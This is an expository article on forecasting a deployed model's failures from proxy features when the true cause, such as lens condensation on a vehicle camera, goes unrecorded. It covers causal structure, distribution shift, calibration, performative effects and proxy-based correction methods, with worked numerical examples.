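# Predicting failures from proxy features when the causal feature is unobserved

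## Failure regions, hidden causes and proxies

When the cause of a deployed model's errors is missing from the data, recorded features that tend to occur together with that cause can serve as proxies. Predicting failures from proxy features means using them to estimate how likely the model is to err. The subject draws on statistics, causal inference and machine-learning research on where models fail.

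Suppose a vehicle has a camera and an object detector, a model that locates cars, pedestrians and other objects in each frame. The detector fails on a frame if it misses or misplaces an object. It fails on 40% of frames when there is condensation on the lens and 2% when the lens is clear. Condensation is present 10% of the time, but nobody records it. A moisture alarm in the camera housing sounds in 80% of cases with condensation and 10% of cases without it. The log doesn't store the frames. For each one, it records only the state of the alarm and whether the detector failed.

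The figures are hypothetical, but condensation is a real problem for vehicle cameras. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists it among the ways such cameras fail. It can appear when the outside temperature drops sharply, and it leaves halos on the image. Ceccarelli and Secci overlaid three transparent images of condensation on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset and ran six object detectors on the result. Condensation severely affected all six, and the damage depended on how much of the image it covered.

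### The basic terms

A failure region is a set of inputs or situations in which a deployed model errs much more often than it does on average. The detector's average failure rate is 5.8%, so the frames with condensation, at 40%, form a failure region. Machine-learning papers usually call this an error slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define one as a subset whose expected loss exceeds that of the whole population by more than a chosen margin ε:

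E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead compares cases of the same true class with and without some attribute. For the camera, that would be 40% against 2% rather than against 5.8%. Either comparison requires a decision about how large the difference must be to count as "much" worse. Yu and colleagues also ask that a slice be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. Without some such condition, the set of all frames on which the detector happened to fail would qualify, with an error rate of 100%, but it would be useless for predicting new failures. A region can also consist of parts of images. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for error slices among the individual objects in a picture, including errors that depend on an object's surroundings.

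The hidden cause, U, is the unrecorded variable that makes the model fail, which here is condensation. The failure mechanism, P(fail | U), is how often the model fails at each value of U, here 40% of the time with condensation and 2% without. A proxy, W, is a recorded feature that is statistically associated with U, such as the moisture alarm. The proxy link, P(W | U), is how often each value of W appears at each value of U. The alarm sounds 80% of the time with condensation and 10% without. The failure forecast, P(fail | W), is the estimated probability of failure given the proxy, which is about 20% when the alarm sounds and 3% when it is silent.

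Treating U as binary is a simplification that can be harmful. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests of rain on the lens, one detector's average precision (a summary of detection accuracy, out of 100) ranged from 38 to 87 depending on which picture of raindrops they used, against about 87 on clean images. A single failure rate for "rain" would average over drizzle and downpour, so it would change whenever the mix did. Most of the detectors tolerated most of the scratches and dirt, so altering the image does not always cause failure.

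### Conditional probabilities and arrows

P(A | B) means the share of cases with A among the cases with B, and it generally differs from P(B | A). For example, the alarm sounds in 80% of condensation cases, but only about 47% of alarms occur when condensation is present, because clear-lens frames are much more common and the alarm sounds on a tenth of them.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) explains that an arrow from A to B in a causal graph means that forcing A to a different value, with all else held constant, should change how likely B is. The camera example has arrows from condensation to the alarm and from condensation to failure, but none between the alarm and failure. Disconnecting the alarm would not prevent any failures, whereas drying the lens would change both how often the alarm sounds and how often the detector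 fails.

This structure, a common cause with two effects, is called a fork. The two effects are correlated, but they are conditionally independent given the cause. Among frames with condensation, for example, the detector fails equally often whether or not the alarm sounds. This independence is an assumption about the hardware and could be false. Ceccarelli and Secci note that moisture inside the camera body can cause other malfunctions. The alarm would then help predict failures even when the state of the lens is known.

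*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes two other causal structures, the chain and the collider. In a chain, such as a temperature drop that causes condensation that causes failure, the ends also become independent once the middle is known. In a collider, two causes share an effect, and independent causes become dependent once the effect is known. Suppose that darkness also makes the detector fail, and that it occurs independently of condensation. If a failed frame was dark, the darkness may account for the failure, so condensation becomes less likely.

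A collection of failures is therefore a poor place to learn how a proxy behaves. For example, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), includes a system that should detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether that system works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. These crashes are good evidence that an alarm of this kind can miss, but calculating how often it misses also requires data on the drives through fog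 and glare that ended safely. The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla described limitations in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### Visible but unlabeled, or absent

When people report that a cause "is not in the data", they may mean either of two things.

Sometimes the cause is present in the raw input but unlabeled. The best-known case, from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), is a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The classifier performed far worse on patients without a drain than its overall results suggested, and those patients matter most because they have not yet been treated. The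 drain is visible in the images, but the label "pneumothorax" does not record it. Butler and colleagues describe something similar in photographs of skin lesions, where clinicians' markings appear in the image.

In other cases, the input contains no trace of the cause. For example, a doctor may treat a patient without anyone recording the treatment. A treated patient and an untreated one can then have identical records, and no model of any size can use those records to tell them apart.

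Let X be the complete raw input and U the cause. The cause is visible if P(U | X) is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every input. Some function of the input then recovers U, and the work is to find that function or pay people to label examples. If P(U | X) stays well between 0 and 1 for many inputs, the cause is absent, and more records of the same type give a more precise estimate of that probability without moving it closer to 0 or 1. In the camera example, condensation shows up in the frames, so an engineer who kept them could label it. The log discards the frames, so the cause is absent for anyone forecasting from the log.

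A visible cause of failure can still be hard to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging do not always match the available metadata, while the usual methods for protecting the worst-off group assume that the groups are already known. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a harder problem, which affects the many search methods that look for clusters of errors in the classifier's internal representation of the images. Training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variation, which may include the differences in image acquisition that cause the errors. A cause can therefore be visible in the pixels but largely missing from the representation that these methods search.

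### What a proxy is not

Proxies are easy to confuse with spurious features. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon explains the relationship, and altering the tide would not directly affect the light, yet the relationship is probably stable and may be useful. By that definition, the correlation between the moisture alarm and detector failure is also spurious, but that does not make it less useful for prediction.

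Machine-learning researchers tend to use "spurious" more narrowly. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not itself predict the label. The worry is that a classifier will come to rely on such an attribute in its own task, whereas a proxy is used to predict that classifier's errors. The same attribute can be both. For example, a chest drain is a spurious feature for a pneumothorax classifier, but once somebody has labeled the drains, the absence of one is a useful warning that the classifier may be wrong.

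A noisy measurement of the cause is a special case of a proxy, one whose value depends on the cause, random error and nothing else relevant. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) assume a proxy of this type, a noisy observation of the unobserved variable U that is independent of every other variable once U is known. Their example is a patient's home region as a proxy for income, which arguably strains the assumption because where people live can affect their health in ways unrelated to income. A proxy can also be one of the causes of the hidden variable rather than a measurement of it, as outside temperature is for condensation.

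A proxy label stands in for the outcome rather than the cause. A standard example is health-care cost used as a substitute for medical need. Recorded diagnoses are another, and their meaning can change. Sontag's lecture *Dataset Shift* shows a chart of diabetes in the United States that spans a change of definition. In 1997 the fasting glucose threshold fell from 140 to 126 milligrams per decilitre, so a patient at 130 met the new definition without any change in health. For the camera, a proxy label might be sudden braking, logged in place of detection errors. A poor proxy feature makes a forecast vague, but with a poor proxy label the model predicts something other than the intended outcome, and comparing its forecasts with the same labels will not reveal the mistake.

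### When the environment changes

People often fit a forecast in one environment (the source) and use it in another (the target). Much of the theory concerns predicting a general outcome Y from features X. For failure forecasts, Y is the deployed model's error.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. If the feature is outside temperature, a fleet that moves to a region with colder nights meets different temperatures, but the detector still fails as often as before at any given temperature. (Reddy and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any change in P(X).)

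Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Failures become more common, but the alarm still sounds in the same share of failed frames as before and in the same share of successful frames as before.

A latent shift is a change in how common the hidden cause is, while the way everything else depends on it stays the same. For example, the fleet moves to a damp coast, and condensation rises from 10% of the time to 30%. The detector still fails on 40% of frames with condensation and 2% of the others, and the alarm is as sensitive as before. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call this latent subgroup shift, Butler and colleagues call it confounder shift, and Reddy and colleagues call it hidden confounding shift. When U affects both the features and the outcome, the shift generally changes both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y), so methods built for covariate or label shift do not apply.

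Many changes are none of these. A new alarm with a lower threshold alters the proxy link, and an update to the detector alters the failure mechanism. Butler and colleagues stress that changes with different origins can look identical in the statistics. In their fictional example, a sepsis model stops working at a second hospital, and investigators reweight the data to match the new patients, with little benefit. The model failed because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the measurements needed calibration.

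### Scoring a forecast

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often written AUC), is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With failed frames as the positive cases, the forecast from the moisture alarm has an AUROC of about 0.72. Knowing whether the lens has condensation would raise this only to 0.81, because some failures happen on clear lenses. The same alarm has an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting condensation.

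An AUROC therefore means little unless we know what the model was predicting. Sontag shows a model that separated 2013 wound-care records from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.98. This is strong evidence that the inputs had changed, but it does not show whether the relation between inputs and healing had also changed, which a forecaster would most want to know.

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 20% of the frames given a 20% chance of failure do fail. Good calibration does not guarantee a good AUROC, or the reverse. Halving every probability in a calibrated forecast ruins its calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking is the same. A forecast of 5.8% for every frame is perfectly calibrated in the source environment but has an AUROC of 0.5. A forecast calibrated in one environment may also be miscalibrated in another. Butler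 and colleagues give the example of a model developed on hospital admissions, which may be miscalibrated in primary care, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease.

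## When a forecast from a proxy holds and how it breaks

The moisture alarm predicts failures because it carries information about the lens. To see how much, take all the frames with a given alarm state w, split them by the state of the lens u, and average the failure rates:

P(fail | w) = Σ_u P(fail | u, w) × P(u | w)

This identity holds for any variables, whatever causes what. It is simpler for the camera, where the alarm and failure are conditionally independent given the state of the lens. P(fail | u, w) is then just the failure mechanism, 40% or 2%, and P(u | w) follows from Bayes' rule:

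P(u | w) = P(w | u) × P(u) / P(w)

Condensation and the alarm occur together on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of frames, and the alarm sounds with a clear lens on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. So the alarm sounds on 17% of frames, and 8/17 = 47.1% of those have condensation. Of the 83% of frames without the alarm, 2.4% have condensation. The forecasts are:

- with the alarm: 0.471 × 0.40 + 0.529 × 0.02 = 19.9%
- without it: 0.024 × 0.40 + 0.976 × 0.02 = 2.9%
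- overall: 0.17 × 0.199 + 0.83 × 0.029 = 5.8%

An engineer who has only the log can't do this calculation, but could get the same 19.9% and 2.9% by counting failures with and without the alarm, given enough frames.

By this decomposition, the forecast depends on the failure mechanism, the proxy link and how common the hidden cause is. When the fleet moves, the forecast stays correct if all three are the same in the target and every proxy value there also occurred in the source. A change in any of the three can make it wrong. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives the same decomposition for an outcome with some unobserved causes. A change in the mix of unobserved causes can change how the outcome relates to the recorded features, even if the causes still produce the outcome in the same way. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues)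 makes this point about proxies in particular.

### Four changes

The table shows the true failure rates in the source and after four separate changes. The forecaster doesn't know about the changes and keeps predicting a failure rate of 19.9% with the alarm and 2.9% without it.

| Environment | Failure rate with alarm | Failure rate without alarm | Overall failure rate | AUROC of the old forecast |
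|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 19.9% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.72 |
| Condensation on 40% of frames | 34.0% | 6.9% | 17.2% | 0.72 |
| Alarm sounds at random | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.50 |
| Heater clears the lens when the alarm sounds | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.48 |
| New detector | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 0.56 |

When condensation rises to 40% of frames, both forecasts are much too low. The average prediction is 9.4%, but the detector fails on 17.2% of frames. Frames with the alarm are still riskier than frames without it. The alarm is eight times as likely to sound with condensation as without, so an alarm multiplies the odds of condensation by eight, whatever they were before, and silence multiplies them by 0.22. Frames with the alarm are therefore more likely to have condensation at any base rate between 0 and 1, and more likely to fail as long as condensation makes failure more likely.

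This argument requires a hidden cause with only two values. Suppose the target also has mud, which was too rare in the source to matter. The detector fails on 90% of muddy frames, and the alarm, which responds to moisture, sounds on 10% of them. If half of the frames have mud, 10% have condensation and the rest are clear, the failure rate is 46% with the alarm and 51% without it. The ranking has reversed because most frames without an alarm are now muddy, even though the alarm and the detector work exactly as before.

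A rise in condensation might not be a pure latent shift either. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a continuous quantity that exceeds a threshold. Moving the population average changes how common the disease is, but it also changes a test's sensitivity and specificity, by as much as 30%, because the mix of mild and severe cases changes. Condensation on a damp coast would probably be heavier as well as more common, so both the proxy link and the failure mechanism would change.

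An out-of-date forecast can still be better than none. After the rise to 40%, the mean squared distance between the forecast and the true failure rate is 0.009. Ignoring the alarm and predicting 5.8% every time would give 0.030. Zuo and Wang derive a similar result for a linear model in which the outcome has one observed and one unobserved cause. In their model, shifting the mean of the unobserved cause never makes it better to drop the proxy, but adding enough noise to the proxy does.

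A faulty sensor is an extreme case of such noise. If the alarm sounds at random on 17% of frames, the failure rate is 5.8% whether it sounds or not. This fault is hard to notice, because the alarm sounds as often as it used to and the average forecast still equals the average failure rate. An engineer could find it only with outcomes from the target, or with another recorded feature that used to vary with the alarm.

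With the heater, the old forecast gives its highest probability of failure to the safest frames. This happens if the heater clears the lens before the camera takes the frame and the log still records the alarm as before. Frames with the alarm now have a clear lens and fail 2.0% of the time. Frames without the alarm still fail 2.9% of the time, because they include those where the alarm missed the condensation.

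Replacing the detector changes the failure mechanism without affecting the lens or the alarm. Suppose the new detector fails on 10% of frames with condensation and 3% of the others. It fails less often overall, but the forecast is now much too high for frames with the alarm and slightly too low for the rest. If a detector failed less often with condensation than with a clear lens, the forecast would also rank the two groups in the wrong order.

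Language model updates often improve average performance but make some answers worse. A "negative flip" is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60% in some updates. These flips were more frequent when the new model was only slightly better. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict them from the models' behavior. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler math. On harder math and code, measures of how far the two models' probabilities differed were more often useful. No signal was best for every update, so a forecast fitted to one version needs checking on the next.

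### The size of the error

With a binary cause, an unchanged failure mechanism, and failure independent of the proxy given the cause, the failure rate is 0.02 + 0.38 × P(U = 1 | w). Here 0.38 is the difference between the two failure rates, 40% and 2%. Subtracting the source from the target gives the forecast's error:

P_target(fail | w) − P_source(fail | w) = 0.38 × [P_target(U = 1 | w) − P_source(U = 1 | w)]

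When condensation rose to 40% of frames, the chance of condensation given an alarm went from 47.1% to 84.2%. Multiplying that 37.1-point change by 0.38 gives 14.1 points, the gap between the forecast of 19.9% and the true rate of 34.0%. With the heater, that chance fell from 47.1% to zero, so the true rate is 17.9 points below the forecast.

The same factor makes the proxy useful. The two source forecasts differ by 17.0 points, which is 0.38 times the difference between 47.1% and 2.4%. If condensation had little effect on the detector, relying on the alarm could not cause large forecast errors, but the alarm would not be worth consulting.

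For a hidden cause with any number of values, let m(u) be the failure rate at u. Then:

|P_target(fail | w) − P_source(fail | w)| ≤ (max m − min m) × TV(w)

TV(w) = ½ Σ_u |P_target(u | w) − P_source(u | w)|

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The error is Σ_u m(u) × [P_target(u | w) − P_source(u | w)]. Let c be the midpoint between the highest and lowest failure rates. Replacing m(u) with m(u) − c leaves the sum unchanged, because the differences in probability add up to zero. The absolute value of each m(u) − c is at most half the range of failure rates, and the absolute differences in probability add up to 2 × TV(w), so the absolute error is at most the range times TV(w).

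The bound is exact for a binary cause but can be very loose when the cause takes more than two values. For example, if fine mist and large droplets each make the detector fail 40% of the time, replacing mist entirely with droplets could raise TV to as high as 1 without changing the failure rate. If the failure mechanism has also changed, the bound needs an extra term equal to the largest change in the failure rate at any value of u.

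The log is not enough to evaluate this bound. A bench test with known amounts of condensation can supply the range of failure rates. But finding the change in P(u | w) requires either measurements of the lens in the target or an assumption about how far P(u | w) could have drifted. Using that assumption would turn the single forecast into an interval.

### Why the proxy and the cause are related

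How accurate a forecast remains when the environment changes depends on the proxy's position in the causal graph. Outside humidity, for example, is a cause of condensation. Suppose the air is humid 20% of the time, and condensation is present on 30% of humid frames and 5% of dry ones, or 10% of all frames. The forecast failure rates are then 13.4% for humid frames and 3.9% for dry ones.

Now the fleet moves to a coast where the air is humid 80% of the time. Condensation rises to 25% of frames and the overall failure rate to 11.5%. But humid frames still fail 13.4% of the time and dry frames 3.9%, so the humidity forecast remains calibrated. The alarm forecast is no longer calibrated, because the true failure rate is now 29.6% instead of 19.9% with the alarm, and 4.6% instead of 2.9% without it.

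van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the general result. If the features cause the outcome and only their distribution changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, provided that the target has no feature values that were absent from the source. Its AUROC can change. For the humidity forecast it drops from 0.64 to 0.57, because most frames now fall into the same category. If the features are effects of the outcome and only the outcome's frequency changes, the AUROC stays the same and the calibration generally doesn't. The alarm's AUROC for detecting condensation, for instance, stays at 0.85 whatever the base rate.

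But the outcome here is failure, not condensation. Condensation causes both the alarm and failure (a fork), so neither result applies when condensation becomes more common. The alarm's AUROC for failure stayed at 0.72 when condensation rose to 40%, but only because two changes happened to nearly cancel. The share of failed frames with an alarm rose from 58% to 75%, and the share of successful frames with one rose from 14% to 30%.

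van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular prediction models. Prognostic models mostly use causes of the outcome, and diagnostic models mostly use its effects. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC between the original study and the validation had about eight times the variance for prognostic models. This is fairly weak support, since only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models and the data had no quantitative measure of calibration. The theory also has a less obvious consequence. If a model's calibration and AUROC are both stable across several hospitals, the hospitals probably weren't very different, so the result is poor evidence that the model is robust.

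A forecast from a cause-type proxy becomes inaccurate when something other than the proxy makes the hidden cause more common. If worn seals double the rate of condensation at every level of humidity, humid frames fail 24.8% of the time instead of 13.4%. The alarm forecast also generally loses its calibration when condensation becomes more common. But the alarm's link to condensation would not change in this case, so an engineer who could estimate the new base rate could recompute the forecast.

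Other proxies share a cause with the hidden variable. Humid air mists the cabin windows as well as the lens, so drivers tend to run the demister when the lens has condensation. Suppose they use it on 90% of humid frames and 10% of dry ones. The source forecasts are 10.5% with the demister on and 4.2% with it off. On the humid coast, the true rates are 13.1% and 6.8%. A fault in the moisture alarm would not affect this forecast. It stays calibrated if humidity, drivers' habits and the seals all stay the same, but a change in any one of them can make it inaccurate. Recording humidity directly would be better, and would make the demister unnecessary as a proxy.

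Selection can make a feature predict failure even when the two are unrelated in the wider population. Imagine a log that covers only vehicles in a workshop, each admitted because it had a misted camera, a weak battery or both. The battery affects neither the lens nor the detector. Every vehicle in the log with a good battery must therefore have a misted camera, and its detector fails on 40% of frames. If one camera in ten is misted across the fleet, vehicles with weak batteries fail on 5.8% of frames. A good battery strongly predicts failure in the log, but across the whole fleet the failure rate is 5.8% regardless of the battery. The forecast holds within the workshop, even if weak batteries become more common, but it breaks when the intake rule changes. Medical data have similar problems. Butler and colleagues give the example of healthy user bias, where people who take more care of their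 health are overrepresented.

Mazaheri and colleagues argue that when all the direct causes of an outcome are hidden, a forecast shouldn't be limited to features whose relation to the outcome never changes, because no observed feature would qualify. They measure fragility as the information that the environment still provides about the outcome once the features are known. In their model, adding a proxy for a hidden cause reduces this quantity, even though the proxy's own relation to the outcome is unstable. Adding a proxy for something that the outcome and the environment both affect increases it. For the camera, repair tickets might be an example of the second kind, because failures lead to tickets and some depots file them more readily than others.

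### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

The heater reversed the ranking because it acted on the alarm. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses "performativity" for any causal influence of a prediction on its target. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a route can make itself wrong by drawing drivers to that route. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem invalidated economic forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

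The camera example shows why continuity matters. Suppose that after an alarm the heater switches on only if the forecast probability of failure is at least 10%. The true failure rate is 2.0% with the heater on and 19.9% with it off. Any forecast of at least 10% therefore leads to a rate of 2.0%, and any lower forecast leads to 19.9%, so no forecast is correct. An engineer who refits after each round will alternate between forecasts of 2.0% and 19.9% forever.

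Now suppose that the heater works gradually, clearing the lens with a probability of five times the forecast. For any forecast f up to 20%, the failure rate after an alarm is about 0.199 − 0.894f, so a forecast of 10.5% comes true. Repeated refitting converges slowly to this forecast, because each round removes about a tenth of the remaining distance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem of this kind, which guarantees that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model.

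A calibrated forecast may not be the best one to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions influence the outcome, but that these predictions are not always desirable. With the calibrated forecast of 10.5%, the heater clears the lens only about half the time. With the miscalibrated forecast of 19.9%, it clears the lens almost every time, and only 2.1% of frames with an alarm then fail.

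Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast helped. With the original heater, the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.48 while the overall failure rate halved. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case. A hypothetical cancer center reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the patients who would benefit. They die sooner, as predicted, so the model still looks accurate. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it did not change the outcomes.

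### Good predictors and poor levers

The heater prevented failures because it acted on the lens, using the alarm only as a signal. Acting on the proxy itself can be useless, as disconnecting the alarm would be, and sometimes a treatment that improves a proxy makes the outcome worse.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers use surrogate markers in place of outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. This worked for Jardiance, a diabetes drug that US regulators approved for its effect on blood glucose and that later proved to reduce cardiovascular deaths (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*). The same regulators approved aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but later results showed no effect on how patients fared.

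Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named a worse possibility the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose a drying agent in the camera housing halves condensation but sheds dust on the lens. Alarms drop from 17% to 13.5% of frames. The drier lens alone would reduce the failure rate from 5.8% to 3.9%, but if the dust adds four percentage points, the rate rises to 7.9%.

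Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox can occur only if the treatment has a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate (as the dust does), some other factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment fails to improve the surrogate in the people for whom the surrogate matters. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a cancer treatment whose risk of lethal toxicity grows in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, so improving the surrogate might not lengthen survival. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can check conditions like these only in a study that measured the outcome. The result applies to a new study only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays the same, which they consider unlikely.

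The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death after a heart attack, would prevent those deaths. The trial randomized patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and in whom the drugs could suppress them, so the treatment did reduce the proxy, extra heartbeats. But after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

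These counts imply that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.4 and the risk of death from arrhythmia by 2.6. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, gives 2.5 and 3.6, figures probably taken from the trial's 1989 preliminary report. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Other warning signs would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, nonlethal arrhythmias and heart failure were about equally common in both groups.

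The trial's result may not hold in every setting either. According to the review, doctors have wrongly extended it from patients with a recent heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there is no direct evidence.

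## Estimating failure rates from proxies without observing the cause

After condensation rose to 40% of frames, the forecast from the moisture alarm was much too low, but the target's log contained enough information to correct it. The log showed the alarm sounding on 38% of frames, up from 17%. Someone who knows how the alarm responds to condensation can use that share to estimate how many frames have condensation, and then estimate the failure rate, without any recorded failures from the target. With records from several environments, they may not need to know how the alarm responds.

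The methods below assume a latent shift, so they don't cover an alarm that has itself started to behave differently.

### With a known proxy link

Suppose a bench test has confirmed the alarm's two rates, 80% with condensation and 10% without. If a fraction q of frames have condensation, then

share of frames with an alarm = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q

q = (share − 0.1) / 0.7

A share of 38% means that 40% of frames have condensation. The detector fails on 40% of those frames and 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 17.2%.

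Those two failure rates can come from the source log, even though it never mentions condensation. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, describes a matrix correction adapted from Greenland and Lash (2008). It treats the proxy link as a matrix that turns true states into proxy readings, and applies the inverse of that matrix to the readings. In the source, 3.38% of frames have both an alarm and a failure, and 2.42% have a failure without an alarm. The share of frames with both condensation and a failure is then

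(0.9 × 0.0338 − 0.1 × 0.0242) / 0.7 = 0.040

Condensation is present on 10% of source frames, and the detector fails on an estimated 40% of those, compared with 2% of frames with a clear lens. These estimates approach the true rates as the sample grows, even though nobody can tell which frames had condensation. The correction requires that, among frames in the same lens state, the alarm sounds equally often whether or not the detector fails. Given the failure rates and the new prevalence of condensation, Bayes' rule also corrects the predicted chance of failure when the alarm is on and when it is off.

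The divisor, 0.7, is the difference between the alarm's two rates. If the alarm sounded in only 15% of condensation cases, the divisor would be 0.05, and the formula would multiply any error in the measured share by 20 instead of 1.4. With 1,000 independent frames from the target, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2 percentage points for the original alarm and 21 for the weak one. Matching the original alarm's standard error with the weak one would take about 88,000 independent frames, and more with real logs, because consecutive frames from one drive are not independent.

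A mistake about the proxy link also biases the estimate more when the proxy is weak, and more data doesn't correct it. If the alarm actually sounds on 12% of clear lenses, the estimated prevalence is 41.7% with the original alarm and 64% with the weak one, instead of 40%. Pearl points out that such a mistake sometimes leads to impossible probabilities. For example, if the alarm sounded on 8% of frames, the estimated prevalence of condensation would be −3%. If sampling error can't explain the low share, the assumed link is wrong.

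### Learning the proxy link from the log

Most of the theory comes from epidemiology, where the hidden cause is usually a confounder, a variable that affects both a treatment and its outcome. Severity of illness is a common example, because sicker patients are more likely to receive a drug and more likely to die. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, trace how researchers learned to use proxies for confounders. Greenland suggested in 1980 that adjusting for a binary proxy as if it were the confounder generally reduces the bias, provided that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the treatment and the outcome. Some bias remains, which the matrix correction can remove, but only with outside information about how the proxy relates to the confounder. In 2014 Kuroki and Pearl showed that a second proxy can sometimes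 replace that information.

Suppose the fleet has two depots. Condensation is present on 10% of frames at depot A and 30% at depot B, but nobody knows this. The depot can serve as the second proxy, because it is associated with condensation and (by assumption) has no other connection with the alarm or with failure. The log contains the following:

| Share of all frames at the depot | Depot A | Depot B |
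|---|---|---|
| Alarm and failure | 3.38% | 9.74% |
| Failure without an alarm | 2.42% | 3.66% |
| Alarm | 17% | 31% |
| Failure | 5.8% | 13.4% |

Let S be the matrix of alarm shares, with a row for each alarm state and a column for each depot. Let F be the same matrix counting only frames with a failure. Both depend on the proxy link L and on the unknown mix of lens states at each depot, M. F also depends on the failure rates, which go on the diagonal of a matrix D:

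S = L M

F = L D M

F S⁻¹ = L D L⁻¹

The unknown mix has dropped out, so the engineer can calculate F S⁻¹ from the log and get D and L from its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor.) Here the eigenvalues are 0.40 and 0.02, the two failure rates. The eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries add up to 1, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), the alarm's behavior with and without condensation. The log has no labels for the two states, so someone still has to work out that the state with the 40% failure rate is condensation.

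This decomposition does not work if the two states have the same failure rate. Like the matrix correction, it also requires the alarm to be unrelated to failure among frames in the same lens state.

### Bridge functions

Miao and colleagues showed that a forecaster often doesn't need the proxy link at all. They look for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each value of the proxy so that the average of those numbers, at each value of the hidden cause, equals the failure rate there:

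Σ_w h(w) × P(w | u) = P(fail | u)

Nobody can check this equation directly without observing u. But if the depot affects the alarm and failure only through condensation, averaging both sides over the lens states at a depot gives an equation that contains only observed quantities. There is one for each depot:

0.17 × h(alarm) + 0.83 × h(no alarm) = 0.058

0.31 × h(alarm) + 0.69 × h(no alarm) = 0.134

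The solution is h(alarm) = 0.509 and h(no alarm) = −0.034. In the target, where the alarm sounds on 38% of frames, the predicted failure rate is 0.38 × 0.509 − 0.62 × 0.034 = 17.2%. This matches the true rate at a prevalence of 40%, whereas depot A's old forecasts average 9.4%. The bridge values also satisfy the original equation, since 0.8 × 0.509 − 0.2 × 0.034 is 40% and 0.1 × 0.509 − 0.9 × 0.034 is 2%.

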